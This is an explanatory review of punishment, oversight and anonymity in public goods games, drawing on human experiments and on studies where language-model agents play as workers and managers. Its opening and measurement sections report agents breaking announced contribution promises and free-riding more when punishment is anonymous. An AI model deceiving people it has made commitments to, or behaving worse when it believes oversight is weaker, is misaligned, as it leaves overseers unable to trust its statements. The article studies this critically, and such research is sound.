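# Punishment, oversight and anonymity in games played by language-model agents

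## The game, the sanctions and the meanings of anonymity

A public goods game is an experiment about paying for something that everyone shares. Several players each receive the same number of tokens and decide, without seeing one another's choices, how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so a player who put in nothing gets the same share as one who put in everything. Economists have used the game for decades to study when people cooperate. They often add a second stage in which players can pay to take tokens from each other.

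More recently, researchers have run the game with language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) instead of people. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one model a manager with the power to punish the others, and reported that honest models begin to cheat once the punishment is anonymous. Experimenters have used both "cheat" and "anonymous" in several senses, so the meaning of this claim depends on how the two words are defined.

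### One round of the game

Player *i* earns

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{m \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where *e* is the number of tokens each player starts with, *c* is a player's contribution, *m* is the multiplier and *N* is the number of players. The first part is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the multiplied pot. Seyedin and colleagues use five players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, which gives these results:

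| | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five put in 20 | 160 | 32 | – | 160 |
| Four put in 20, one keeps everything | 128 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| Nobody puts in anything | 0 | – | 20 | 100 |

In the middle row, the player who kept everything earns 13.6 tokens more than under full cooperation, and each of the other four earns 6.4 less. Economists call this problem free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while taking an equal share of the pot.

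Each token a player contributes becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the five players. The contributor gets back 0.32 tokens and so loses 0.68, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. This is true whatever the other four do, so a player who cares only about their own earnings in that round should contribute nothing. The same dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players.

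The temptation varies with the parameters, so raw token counts are hard to compare across experiments. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a multiplier of 5, and each contributed token returns 0.5 to its owner, so a player loses less by giving and the group gains far more. Experimenters usually repeat the round, commonly ten to twenty times, which gives players a reason to think about how the others will react.

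### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and returns text. It doesn't retain the game's history between rounds, so ordinary software has to run the game. Each round, a program writes out the rules and the history so far, sends this text (the prompt) to the model, reads a number from the reply, calculates everyone's earnings and adds the results to the next prompt. An "agent" in these experiments is a model plus this loop.

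*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes its full prompts, which are fairly typical. Each agent gets the payoff rule in words, a record of its own decisions and stated reasons over the last five rounds, and a list of what the other agents contributed and earned. It must reply with brief reasoning and a contribution, in a machine-readable format.

Differences between the prompts affect how the results should be interpreted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tell each agent that its sole objective is to maximise its personal score, and Seyedin and colleagues tell their workers to maximise their own total earnings. An agent that free-rides after reading such a prompt has followed its instructions, so descriptions of its behaviour in moral terms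 should be read with caution. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* encourages contributions by reminding agents that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) adds worked payoff examples, so its agents don't have to calculate the payoffs themselves.

The format of the agents' replies also varies. In some games the reply is a single integer. In the game of Seyedin and colleagues, it has separate fields for thinking, a public message, a private message, the contribution, a vote and a campaign speech. Agents can break promises only in games that let them send messages.

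A group of "five agents" is often five separate calls to the same model. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, built groups of four this way from one family of models, Qwen 2.5. Copies given the same prompt can still answer differently, because the software picks each word partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), and once their answers differ, so do their histories. Teo points out that this variety is different from that of a human group, whose members arrive with different dispositions. Madmoun and Lahlou got some real variety by putting four different models in one group.

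Even the description of the other players can change how much a model gives. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and told both models to prioritise collective welfare. In half of the games, they falsely told each model that it was playing against itself. GPT-4o then gave about 2.3 points fewer per round, out of 10, than when it was told it faced "another AI agent", although its opponent was Claude Sonnet 4 both times. The gap shrank to about 0.5 points when Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

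### Contributions, promises and how to count them

Free-riding depends on how many tokens a player gives, while promise-breaking depends on how far that number is from what the player announced. An agent that announces zero and gives zero is free-riding but has kept its promise. An agent that announces 20 and gives 14 has broken its promise, even though it gave 70% of what it had.

In the claim about anonymous punishment, cheating means breaking a promise. Seyedin and colleagues flag a message as deceptive when the gap between the announced and the actual contribution exceeds 5 tokens or 25% of the announced amount. Since nobody can promise more than 20 tokens, 25% of a promise is never more than 5, so only the percentage matters. For example, an agent that promises 4 tokens and gives 2 counts as a cheat.

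When a message contains no number, as many don't, a second language model classifies the intention it expresses as high, medium or low, and the experimenters treat these as promises of about 17.5, 11 and 3.5 tokens. An agent that writes enthusiastically about cooperation and then contributes 13 is therefore counted as breaking a promise, even though it never named a figure. This may be a reasonable way to catch empty talk, but the agent hasn't told an outright lie.

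Groups can have the same cooperation rate but contribute very different amounts. Seyedin and colleagues count a decision as cooperative if the contribution is above zero, and the cooperation rate is the share of decisions that are cooperative. The mean contribution is the average number of tokens put in. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing in groups of its own copies with no manager, had a cooperation rate of 100% both when the agents could not talk and when they could post public messages, but its mean contribution rose from 10 tokens without messages to 20 with them. Under the payoff formula, that increase raises earnings from 26 to 32 tokens a round.

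Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a free-rider if it contributes 5 tokens or fewer and a high contributor if it contributes 15 or more. An agent that gives 3 tokens every round would therefore be a free-rider in their experiment but a perfect cooperator in the other one.

When players can punish, higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings either. In a punishment game run by Madmoun and Lahlou, letting agents send a one-word message raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou say agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

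### Who punishes and who watches

Punishment in these games is a deduction from someone's earnings. Under peer punishment, every player can spend their own earnings to reduce another player's. Under central punishment, only one player or institution can punish. Some experiments also let players pay to reward each other, and "sanctions" covers both punishments and rewards.

The standard version of peer punishment comes from an experiment with people in Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. Players in groups of four saw what everyone had contributed, and each could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings from the first stage. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten points cost 30. If three players each assigned three points to a free-rider, they would remove 90%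 of that player's earnings for 4 tokens each. One player acting alone would pay 25 tokens for nearly the same effect.

Each of the three would still prefer that the other two pay for the punishment. Leaving this cost to others is called second-order free-riding. Peer punishment can also be misdirected, because the rules let a player punish someone who contributed at least as much as they did. Economists call this antisocial punishment.

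Experiments with language models mostly use a simpler ratio, in which one token spent on punishment removes three from the target. In the worked round above, spending 5 tokens would take 15 from the free-rider, slightly more than the 13.6 gained by keeping everything, though deterrence also depends on how likely the punishment is. In Seyedin and colleagues' Hierarchical Game, a manager may spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment. The payoff formula subtracts this spending from the manager's own earnings, so central punishment also reduces the punisher's payoff.

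Oversight means that someone observes individual contributions, whether or not the observer can do anything about them. Experimenters often introduce oversight and punishment together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed behaviour. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players saw only the group total in the game without punishment but saw every individual contribution in the game with it. Fehr and Gächter noticed the problem and ran two extra sessions without punishment in which everyone could see each contribution. People contributed the same as before, so the difference in what players saw probably does little harm to the result.

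That reassurance applies to people. A list of individual contributions changes a language model's prompt, and an experimenter would have to check the effect of that change separately. The Hierarchical Game has the same overlap in a stronger form, because adding the manager introduces an observer, a punisher and a source of rewards all at once, although the workers still see only the total.

### Three things called anonymity

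Suppose that in the worked round Players 1 to 4 each put in 20 tokens and Player 5 puts in nothing. Player 2 then pays 5 tokens to take 15 from Player 5. In a fully open game, everyone reads that Player 2 took 15 tokens from Player 5 for contributing nothing. An experimenter could hide part of that in three ways while leaving every token where it is:

- **The contributor is anonymous.** Everyone reads that Player 2 took 15 tokens from whoever contributed nothing. The contributions appear as a list without names, and Player 2 aimed at the zero.
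- **The punisher is anonymous.** Everyone reads that somebody took 15 tokens from Player 5 for contributing nothing.
- **The punishment is unexplained and unseen.** Player 5 alone reads that Player 2 took 15 tokens, with no reason given. The others read nothing.

These changes could plausibly work in different ways. Hiding contributors' identities protects free-riders' reputations, and hiding punishers' identities makes it hard to retaliate against them. Punishing a player privately and without giving a reason keeps both the target and other players from learning from the punishment.

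Some experiments vary only one of them. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes groups of ten agents whose behaviour is either anonymous or public, in a game whose payoff formula has no term for punishment at all. Any effect of anonymity there has to come from hiding the contributors. Others fix a particular mixture and leave it alone, and the mixtures differ a good deal:

| Experiment | Who can link a contribution to a player | What the punished player learns | What the others learn |
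|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, people | Nobody from one round to the next; the amounts appear in random order | The total points against them | Nothing |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nobody from one round to the next; the labels change every round | The total punishment received | Each agent's totals under that round's label, without reasons |
| Seyedin and colleagues, transparent | The manager | The loss and the manager's justification | The same |
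| Seyedin and colleagues, hidden | The manager | What happened to them | Nothing |
| Seyedin and colleagues, anonymous | The manager | A loss of tokens, with no source or reason | Nothing |

The first row covers the best-known demonstration that punishment sustains cooperation among people. Contributors and punishers were anonymous throughout, yet average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment. So hiding the punisher's name does not by itself ruin cooperation, at least among people who know they have been punished and can see what everyone gave.

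The anonymous condition of the Hierarchical Game omits the manager's name, but this conceals very little because only the manager can punish, and Seyedin and colleagues concede that a target could guess the source. The condition also withholds the justification, leaves the target uncertain whether the missing tokens were a punishment at all, and hides the whole event from the other workers. Moving from the transparent to the anonymous condition therefore changes several things at once. The hidden condition only partly separates them, by hiding the punishment from the other workers while still letting the target know what happened.

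Transparent punishment may also reveal individual contributions. Workers in this game see only the group total, but a manager might publicly justify a fine by saying that Agent 3 gave 2 tokens. A worker under transparent punishment therefore risks public exposure as well as the fine, and either could explain a difference in honesty between the two conditions.

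## What theory predicts about fines, detection and anonymity

A fine deters free-riding if a player expects to lose at least as much from it as free-riding would bring in. The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the usual first approximation, which multiplies the size of a punishment by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine then deters about as well as a certain fine of $100. If a player gains *G* by free-riding and faces a fine *F* with probability *p*, free-riding stops paying when

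$$pF \ge G$$

This condition gives a lost token the same weight as a gained one. Stigler also quotes a more general formula from Gary Becker, whose 1968 article his theory builds on. In that formula, people weigh outcomes by how much they value them, so a person who dislikes risk would stop free-riding at a lower probability. The simpler condition suits the Hierarchical Game because the prompt tells workers to maximise their total earnings.

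### How far the manager's budget goes

A worker in the Hierarchical Game gains 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20. The manager's 10 punishment tokens can remove 30 from one worker, so to deter this, *p* must be at least 13.6/30, or about 45%. Detection is certain because the manager sees every contribution, so *p* is how often workers expect the manager to punish withholding.

The budget thins out quickly when several workers free-ride and the manager divides it evenly:

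| Workers who withhold everything | Fine for each | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45% |
| 2 | 15 | 91% |
| 3 | 10 | Not even certainty is enough |
| 4 | 7.5 | Not even certainty is enough |

A worker's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If it is sure the manager will act and expects at most one colleague to free-ride, it earns more by contributing. If it expects two or more to free-ride, it earns more by free-riding too. The same manager with the same budget could end up with a group that contributes everything or nothing. Rewards can help get a group out of the zero-contribution outcome, because the manager can add 30 tokens to a lone contributor's earnings, more than twice what contributing costs.

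The manager must also fine the right people. Stigler points out that convicting the innocent encourages crime, since innocence then gives less protection from punishment. In the game, deterrence depends on the difference between a free-rider's chance of a fine and a contributor's. If the manager takes 30 tokens from contributors 20% of the time, it must take 30 from free-riders at least 65% of the time to deter free-riding.

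The size of the fine should also rise with the offence. Stigler's example is a thief who loses a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Suppose the manager imposes a flat fine of 15 tokens for any shortfall, but only half the time. The expected loss of 7.5 tokens outweighs the gain from withholding up to 11 tokens, but not the gain from withholding 20, so a worker who withholds anything should withhold everything. A fine of about 1.4 tokens for each token withheld would remove this incentive, and the fine for withholding 20 tokens would still fit within the manager's budget.

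### Fining only the lowest contributor

The manager can get much more out of its 10 tokens by fining only the lowest contributor. *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) develops such a rule for groups of four. The fine leaves the lowest contributor slightly worse off than the second lowest, so the lowest would do better by giving slightly more than the second lowest. Someone else would then be the lowest and have the same reason to give more. The paper shows that everyone contributing fully is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own.

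The even split failed when three workers gave zero and one gave 20. Under the new rule, each of the three still loses 10 tokens, but a worker who gives a single token is no longer at the bottom and avoids the whole fine for a net cost of 0.68 tokens. The other two can reason the same way, so the lowest contribution keeps rising until everyone gives 20. A worker who then drops back to zero is alone at the bottom and risks losing all 30 tokens. The manager must still act at least 45% of the time, but the number of workers tempted to give less no longer matters.

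The fine must also apply to players who tie for last place. Otherwise, all players could contribute nothing and avoid the fine. *Firing the Right Bullets* (Liu, Riyanto and Zhang, 2019) says that penalizing ties prevents this race to the bottom.

The enforcer only has to know the two lowest contributions to apply the rule, but the players have to know the rule and think through several steps of what the others will do. Andreoni and Gee explained the rule to their participants beforehand. The manager in the Hierarchical Game can punish at its discretion, so workers would have to learn its rule from what it says or from whom it fines.

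### Why anyone would pay to punish

These predictions assume that the manager carries out its threats, but punishing reduces the manager's own earnings. In a game with one round, a self-interested manager gains nothing by spending tokens on punishment, so it won't punish. Workers can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter them. Fehr and Gächter derive the same prediction for peer punishment, where selfish players should contribute exactly as much as they would if nobody could punish.

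When more rounds remain, a manager can gain more from punishing than it spends. Suppose the manager spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a free-rider, who then contributes 20 tokens in the next round instead of none. The manager's share of the increase in the pot is 6.4 tokens, so it is 1.4 tokens ahead after one round. If the manager spent its whole budget on the fine, it would need two rounds to recover the tokens.

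The three other workers also receive 6.4 tokens each without paying anything. When any player can punish, this invites second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who don't punish can exploit. Players could also punish those who fail to punish, but somebody would have to pay for that too, and Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, warn of an infinite regress. They describe limiting this regress by having players pay into a central fine fund before the game, so that anyone who doesn't pay is visible even if nobody has free-ridden yet. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, tested a related system in which a leader punishes using money that followers choose to provide.

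In the Hierarchical Game, only one agent, the manager, can punish, which settles who should do it. But the manager bears the whole cost of punishing and receives only a fifth of the extra money in the pot, so it may still punish less than would be good for the group.

A known last round can also remove the threat of punishment. In round 20 of a 20-round game, punishment can't affect later rounds, so a selfish manager doesn't punish and selfish workers give nothing. Everyone can predict this in round 19, and punishing then wouldn't change it, so the manager doesn't punish in round 19 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, but only if players know which round is last. The shortened worker prompt that Seyedin and colleagues print mentions an election every five rounds but no final round, so their agents may not have been able to reason this way.

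If players don't know which round will be the last, selfish players can sustain cooperation even without fines. Suppose all five players contribute fully until someone free-rides, and then everyone stops for good. The free-rider gains 13.6 tokens once, but then earns 20 tokens instead of 32 in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 53%. Bayer (2019) cites a 1971 theorem by Friedman for the general result in games without an end. He adds that long games with a known end can also support cooperation if a single round has more than one equilibrium. With selfish players, the public goods game has only one, in which nobody contributes.

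Players who stop contributing for good to punish a free-rider hurt the other contributors just as much, whereas a fine can target one player. *When Punishment Pays* argues that in groups larger than two, players can't retaliate against one defector by withdrawing cooperation without further damaging the group's cooperation.

Reputation gives the punisher a different reason to punish, but only if others can see who punished whom. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe justified punishment as a costly signal of social responsibility. The punisher can recover the cost if other people then choose them as a partner. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, built a mathematical model with a cooperation stage and a punishment stage. According to the Max Planck Society's *When reputation is at stake, punishment becomes more responsible*, the model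 suggests that reputation could be the key to sanctions aimed at the right people. In the Hierarchical Game, a manager with a good record might win the next election.

A player who is angry enough at free-riders will pay to punish them even when nobody is watching and even in the last round, which makes the threat believable in every earlier round too. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which even a minority of fair-minded players can enforce full cooperation if they are able to punish. In the same model, without punishment, a minority of selfish players can ruin cooperation for a fair-minded majority. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model told to maximise its own earnings has any similar desire to punish.

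### What anonymity should change

Anonymous punishment removes the same 30 tokens. Workers still know that a manager sees their contributions and can fine them, so the threshold stays at 45%. Direct deterrence therefore gives no reason to expect lower contributions.

The theory gives no reason to expect more broken promises either. Sending a message uses no tokens, so a worker who cares only about tokens might promise 20 whatever it plans to give. A fine for a low contribution changes the promise-breaking rate only by changing contributions, unless the manager fines the broken promise itself. Anonymity can matter only if it changes how often the manager punishes, how often workers believe the manager punishes, or something workers care about besides tokens.

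When fines are secret, the other workers don't learn that punishment happens, so they lose good evidence for estimating *p*. Secrecy could increase or reduce free-riding, although it is usually expected to increase it. Hiding a strict manager's fines makes the manager look more lenient than it is, while hiding a lenient manager's inaction keeps workers from discovering that they could free-ride safely.

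The target no longer learns which act brought on the fine. It may not connect the loss with its low contribution, which would make free-riding seem less risky relative to contributing. Theory therefore predicts more free-riding, or at least slower correction after a fine. The effect should be modest for an agent that can do arithmetic, because it can calculate what it should have earned from the group total and its own contribution. Any shortfall must be a fine, and only the reason for it remains unknown.

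Anonymity makes retaliation harder. People who needn't fear revenge can punish more readily, which should by itself reduce free-riding. Andreoni and Gee cite an experiment in which net earnings rose when people did not learn who had punished them. This reasoning applies better to peer punishment than to the Hierarchical Game, where workers can't fine the manager, though they can vote against the manager or cut their contributions.

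Secrecy also makes the punisher unaccountable. A manager whose decisions nobody sees can save its tokens by not fining free-riders, or it can fine workers without good reason. Both weaken deterrence, so this channel predicts more free-riding. It works against the previous channel, although both arise from this lack of accountability.

Finally, secret punishment carries no public shame. Suppose public exposure feels as bad to a worker as losing another 5 tokens. A transparent punishment is then as bad as losing 35 tokens, and a 39% chance of it is enough to deter free-riding. Under secrecy the threshold returns to 45%, so a worker who puts the chance of punishment at 42% would contribute under transparency but free-ride under secrecy. Shame could affect promises even more directly, because when a total falls short of what everyone announced, workers can learn who broke their word only from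 a public justification. An agent without feelings about exposure might still avoid it if a bad reputation would lose it votes.

The hidden condition helps to separate these channels:

| What anonymity changes | Does hidden punishment change it too? | What would point to this channel |
|---|---|---|
| Others don't see punishment | Yes | Workers react to a colleague's fine only when it is public |
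| The target doesn't know the reason | No | Fined workers raise their contributions less than under hidden punishment |
| Retaliation is harder | No | The manager punishes more, and fined workers vote against it less often |
| The punisher answers to nobody | Mostly | The manager spends less on fining free-riders, or fines more high contributors |
| No public shame | Yes | Naming low contributors without fining them restores honesty |

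An experimenter can't distinguish between these rows using the promise-breaking rate alone. They would also need each worker's contributions in each round, a record of every fine, and each worker's behaviour before and after the first fine. Timing is especially useful because the prompt describes the visibility rule from the start. If workers already break more promises in round 1, they are reacting to the description, since the manager hasn't yet had a chance to fine anyone. If the manager never fines anyone, the transparent, hidden and anonymous conditions differ only in a few sentences of the prompt.

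## Human experiments on punishment and cooperation

People pay to punish others, and they contribute for fear of being punished, although selfish players should do neither. Fehr and Gächter showed this with 112 students in Zurich in early 1996. The students played in groups of four, for ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. The multiplier was 1.6, as in the Hierarchical Game, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to the player who contributed it.

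In some sessions the groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In others, a computer reshuffled 24 students into new groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting later from a free-rider's better behaviour. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
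| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishment more than doubled contributions in fixed groups and tripled them in groups whose members changed. In the last round, one fixed group contributed nothing without punishment and everything with it.

Fixed groups also settled on a common standard. In their last round with punishment, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens. In the changing groups, contributions remained scattered, and only 14% of players made the most common choice in the last round, 15 tokens. Both kinds of group faced the same incentives in that round because the game ended afterwards, so the gap of about 6 tokens must come from players' experience in earlier rounds.

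Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment. When students played without punishment first, contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters added the punishment stage, before anyone had lost a token. All six fixed groups that played in this order gave more in their first round with punishment than in the first round of the whole session. An agent might react the same way if its prompt says that punishment is possible, even if nobody ever punishes.

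The students did punish low contributors. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two thirds of their earnings from the first stage. Players who gave more than the average received far fewer points. Players never learned who had fined them, but those who had given less than their full 20 tokens usually gave more in the round after a fine. In fixed groups they raised their contribution in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average, and in changing groups in 78% of cases, by 3.8 tokens. Contributions in the fixed groups were rising anyway, so the fines probably explain only part of the increase there.

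Why people pay to punish is harder to establish. Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which no two players met more than once, so punishing could not bring any later benefit. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary changing groups, and players punished even in the last round.

Fehr and Gächter think the main motive for punishing is anger. They asked 33 people who had not played the game to imagine meeting a player who gave 2 francs when everyone else gave between 14 and 18. The average anger was 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and it fell to 3.8 when the others had given only 3 to 7. People who imagined being the free-rider expected even more anger from others (6.3). The answers are about imaginary players, but they are consistent with real players raising their contributions before anyone had fined them.

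### What punishment costs the group

Punishment destroys tokens belonging to both the punisher and the punished, and most of this loss comes early. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth round, and roughly 20% more in the last one. Changing groups with punishment earned more only in the last two rounds, and by about 10% at the end. If Fehr and Gächter had stopped the changing groups after five rounds, they would have found that punishment raised contributions but lowered earnings.

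Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied how much a fine cost the punisher and how much it took from the target. Cooperation lasted only when fines cost the punisher little and took a lot from the target. Most experiments with language-model agents let a player spend one token to remove three from another player, so their results may not hold in games where punishment costs more.

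To test whether this early cost would lead people to avoid punishment altogether, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players in a 2006 study choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Players were reluctant to join the sanctioning group at first, but eventually all of them moved there and cooperated strongly.

The original experiment had 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* repeated it with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories, and in five of the seven, the result met every criterion set in advance. The sanctioning group let members reward cooperators as well as punish free-riders, so its success can't be attributed to punishment alone. Participants also chose to join this group, whereas experimenters usually assign agents to a version of the game.

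### Punishing people who contribute

Most of the early experiments were run in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token a player spent on punishment removed three from the punished player. The students were similar in age and social background, and they did not learn who had punished them.

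Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens. Punishment widened that range to between 5.7 and 18:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 participant pools, although the evidence was weak in some of them. They found no significant change in the other five.

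The pools differed mainly in antisocial punishment. Players in every city fined free-riders, and the amounts varied only modestly between cities. But in some cities, players fined people who gave as much as they did, or more, about as harshly as they fined free-riders. Players contributed less in pools with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order).

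Across 273 groups, each point of antisocial punishment was associated with a fall in contributions 2.6 to 4.3 times as large as the rise associated with each point aimed at free-riders, depending on whether the analysis allowed for differences between cities. This is a correlation, and groups in which cooperation is already breaking down may punish more erratically. But it fits Stigler's argument about convicting the innocent. Low contributors also responded less to fines in participant pools with more antisocial punishment.

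Antisocial punishment is a broader category than its name suggests. It includes cases where a player who gives 5 tokens fines another who also gave 5, perhaps hoping that the other player will give more next time. Herrmann and colleagues accept that some of this punishment may be meant to help the group.

They also consider revenge a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had been fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. These players could not know who had fined them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects. Hiding the punisher's name therefore doesn't prevent retaliation, and players may retaliate against the wrong person.

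Revenge doesn't explain the differences between cities very well, though. The link between being fined and fining contributors was statistically significant in only two of the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul, yet it was significant in five pools with little antisocial punishment, including Boston and Zurich.

Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The participants were all students, and countries with different legal systems also differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't establish what causes antisocial punishment. It does show that the same rules can produce opposite results in different populations, so results from a single language model, like results from students in a single city, may not generalize.

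Contributions were highest in Boston, and they stayed high even though about four in ten players there never punished anyone. Of 56 people in Boston, *Punishment Strategies across Societies* counts 23 who never punished, 25 who punished only free-riders, 2 who punished only cooperators and 6 who punished both. Some of the 23 may have punished no one because they met few free-riders.

In all of these games, players who were fined could not retaliate directly. In 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which they could fine their punishers in return. Players retaliated against roughly a quarter of punishments, and cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did in a game with no punishment. Much of the success of peer punishment in the earlier experiments may therefore depend on the rule that prevented direct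 retaliation.

### When punishment raises or lowers earnings

Because results vary this much, averages across many experiments are useful but incomplete. A 2011 meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange found that punishment increased cooperation moderately and that rewards worked about as well. A later meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment worked better in societies where people trust each other more, which broadly matches the differences between cities.

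Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, object that the experiments in such comparisons may differ in their rules, participants and procedures all at once, and that experiments that found no effect may never have been published. So they ran their own experiment on a similar scale, with 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game. They varied 14 features together, including group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds), the return on a contribution and the cost of imposing a fine. They matched every version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical version that did not.

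The researchers first ran 320 versions of the game once each to look for patterns, then tested those patterns on 40 new versions, running each 8 to 12 times. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first set and from 74% to 82% in the second.

Average earnings, however, were lower with punishment. Alsobay and colleagues measure earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the first set, punishment lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63, which in the five-player game described at the start would be a fall from about 143 tokens per round to about 138. In the second set, the average fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

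The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one version from the second set, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81. A researcher who ran only one of these versions could have reached a confident conclusion about punishment that the other version contradicts.

High starting contributions probably explain part of the average loss. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave less than 40% of their tokens without punishment, so punishment could raise contributions a lot. When people already give 73%, there is less to gain, but every fine still costs tokens. The same would be true of agents that contribute nearly everything without the threat of punishment.

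Whether players could chat was the best predictor of how punishment would affect earnings. The next best was framing, or whether the tokens started in each player's private account or in the shared pot. The other strong predictors were whether players had to give all or nothing, the number of rounds, whether players could see each other's earnings, and whether they could also pay to reward each other. Most of these features interacted. For example, how much a longer game improved punishment's effect on earnings depended on whether players could chat.

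A statistical model built from these patterns predicted the results of new experiments better than human forecasters did, including experts in the field. It is therefore risky to guess from intuition how punishment will work in an unfamiliar version of the game, and most games researchers have built for agents are unfamiliar.

One of the 14 features was whether players learned who had punished or rewarded others. It is not among the six predictors that Alsobay and colleagues highlight. This is modest evidence that hiding the punisher's name does not greatly affect a group's earnings, but they did not measure broken promises.

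### Talk with and without punishment

Players who can talk can agree on a plan, which may greatly reduce the need for punishment. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested talk and punishment separately and together. Players drew from a shared resource instead of paying into a pot, so the selfish choice was to take too much. Talking face to face raised the group's returns considerably, even when nobody could enforce their agreement. Punishment without talk helped the group much less once fines and fees were deducted from its earnings. Groups did best when they could talk and also chose their own system of sanctions.

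The conditions favoured cooperation. As Fehr and Gächter point out, the same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build individual reputations, so even selfish players had reasons to cooperate and to punish. Their own experiment removed those reasons and didn't let players talk, so a direct comparison of the two experiments can't show whether talk or punishment works better.

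In 2006, Bochet, Page and Putterman compared several kinds of communication in one public goods experiment. Face-to-face discussion increased contributions strongly, and an anonymous chat room worked almost as well. Players who could exchange only numbers, such as a proposed contribution, contributed no more on balance than players who could not communicate. So people can benefit from talking without seeing or knowing each other, but they seem to need words, perhaps to explain a plan, commit to it or criticise someone who doesn't follow it.

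Experiments with agents often introduce messages and punishment together, so if contributions rise, either could be responsible. To separate their effects, an experimenter needs four versions of the game: one with neither, one with messages only, one with punishment only and one with both. The fourth is necessary because punishment may work differently among players who can talk, as Alsobay and colleagues found. Messages alone can have a large effect on agents too, as they did on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

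Players in the experiments of Fehr and Gächter and of Herrmann and colleagues couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't make promises or break them. The results therefore show how punishment affects free-riding, but not whether it makes people more or less honest.

### A single punisher

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial punishment helps explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state. However, people don't always prefer a central punisher when they can choose. If they can move between groups and agree on how much everyone should give, peer punishment works well with few fines. If they have no chance to agree, peer punishment is less efficient, and groups in which an elected judge punishes come to dominate.

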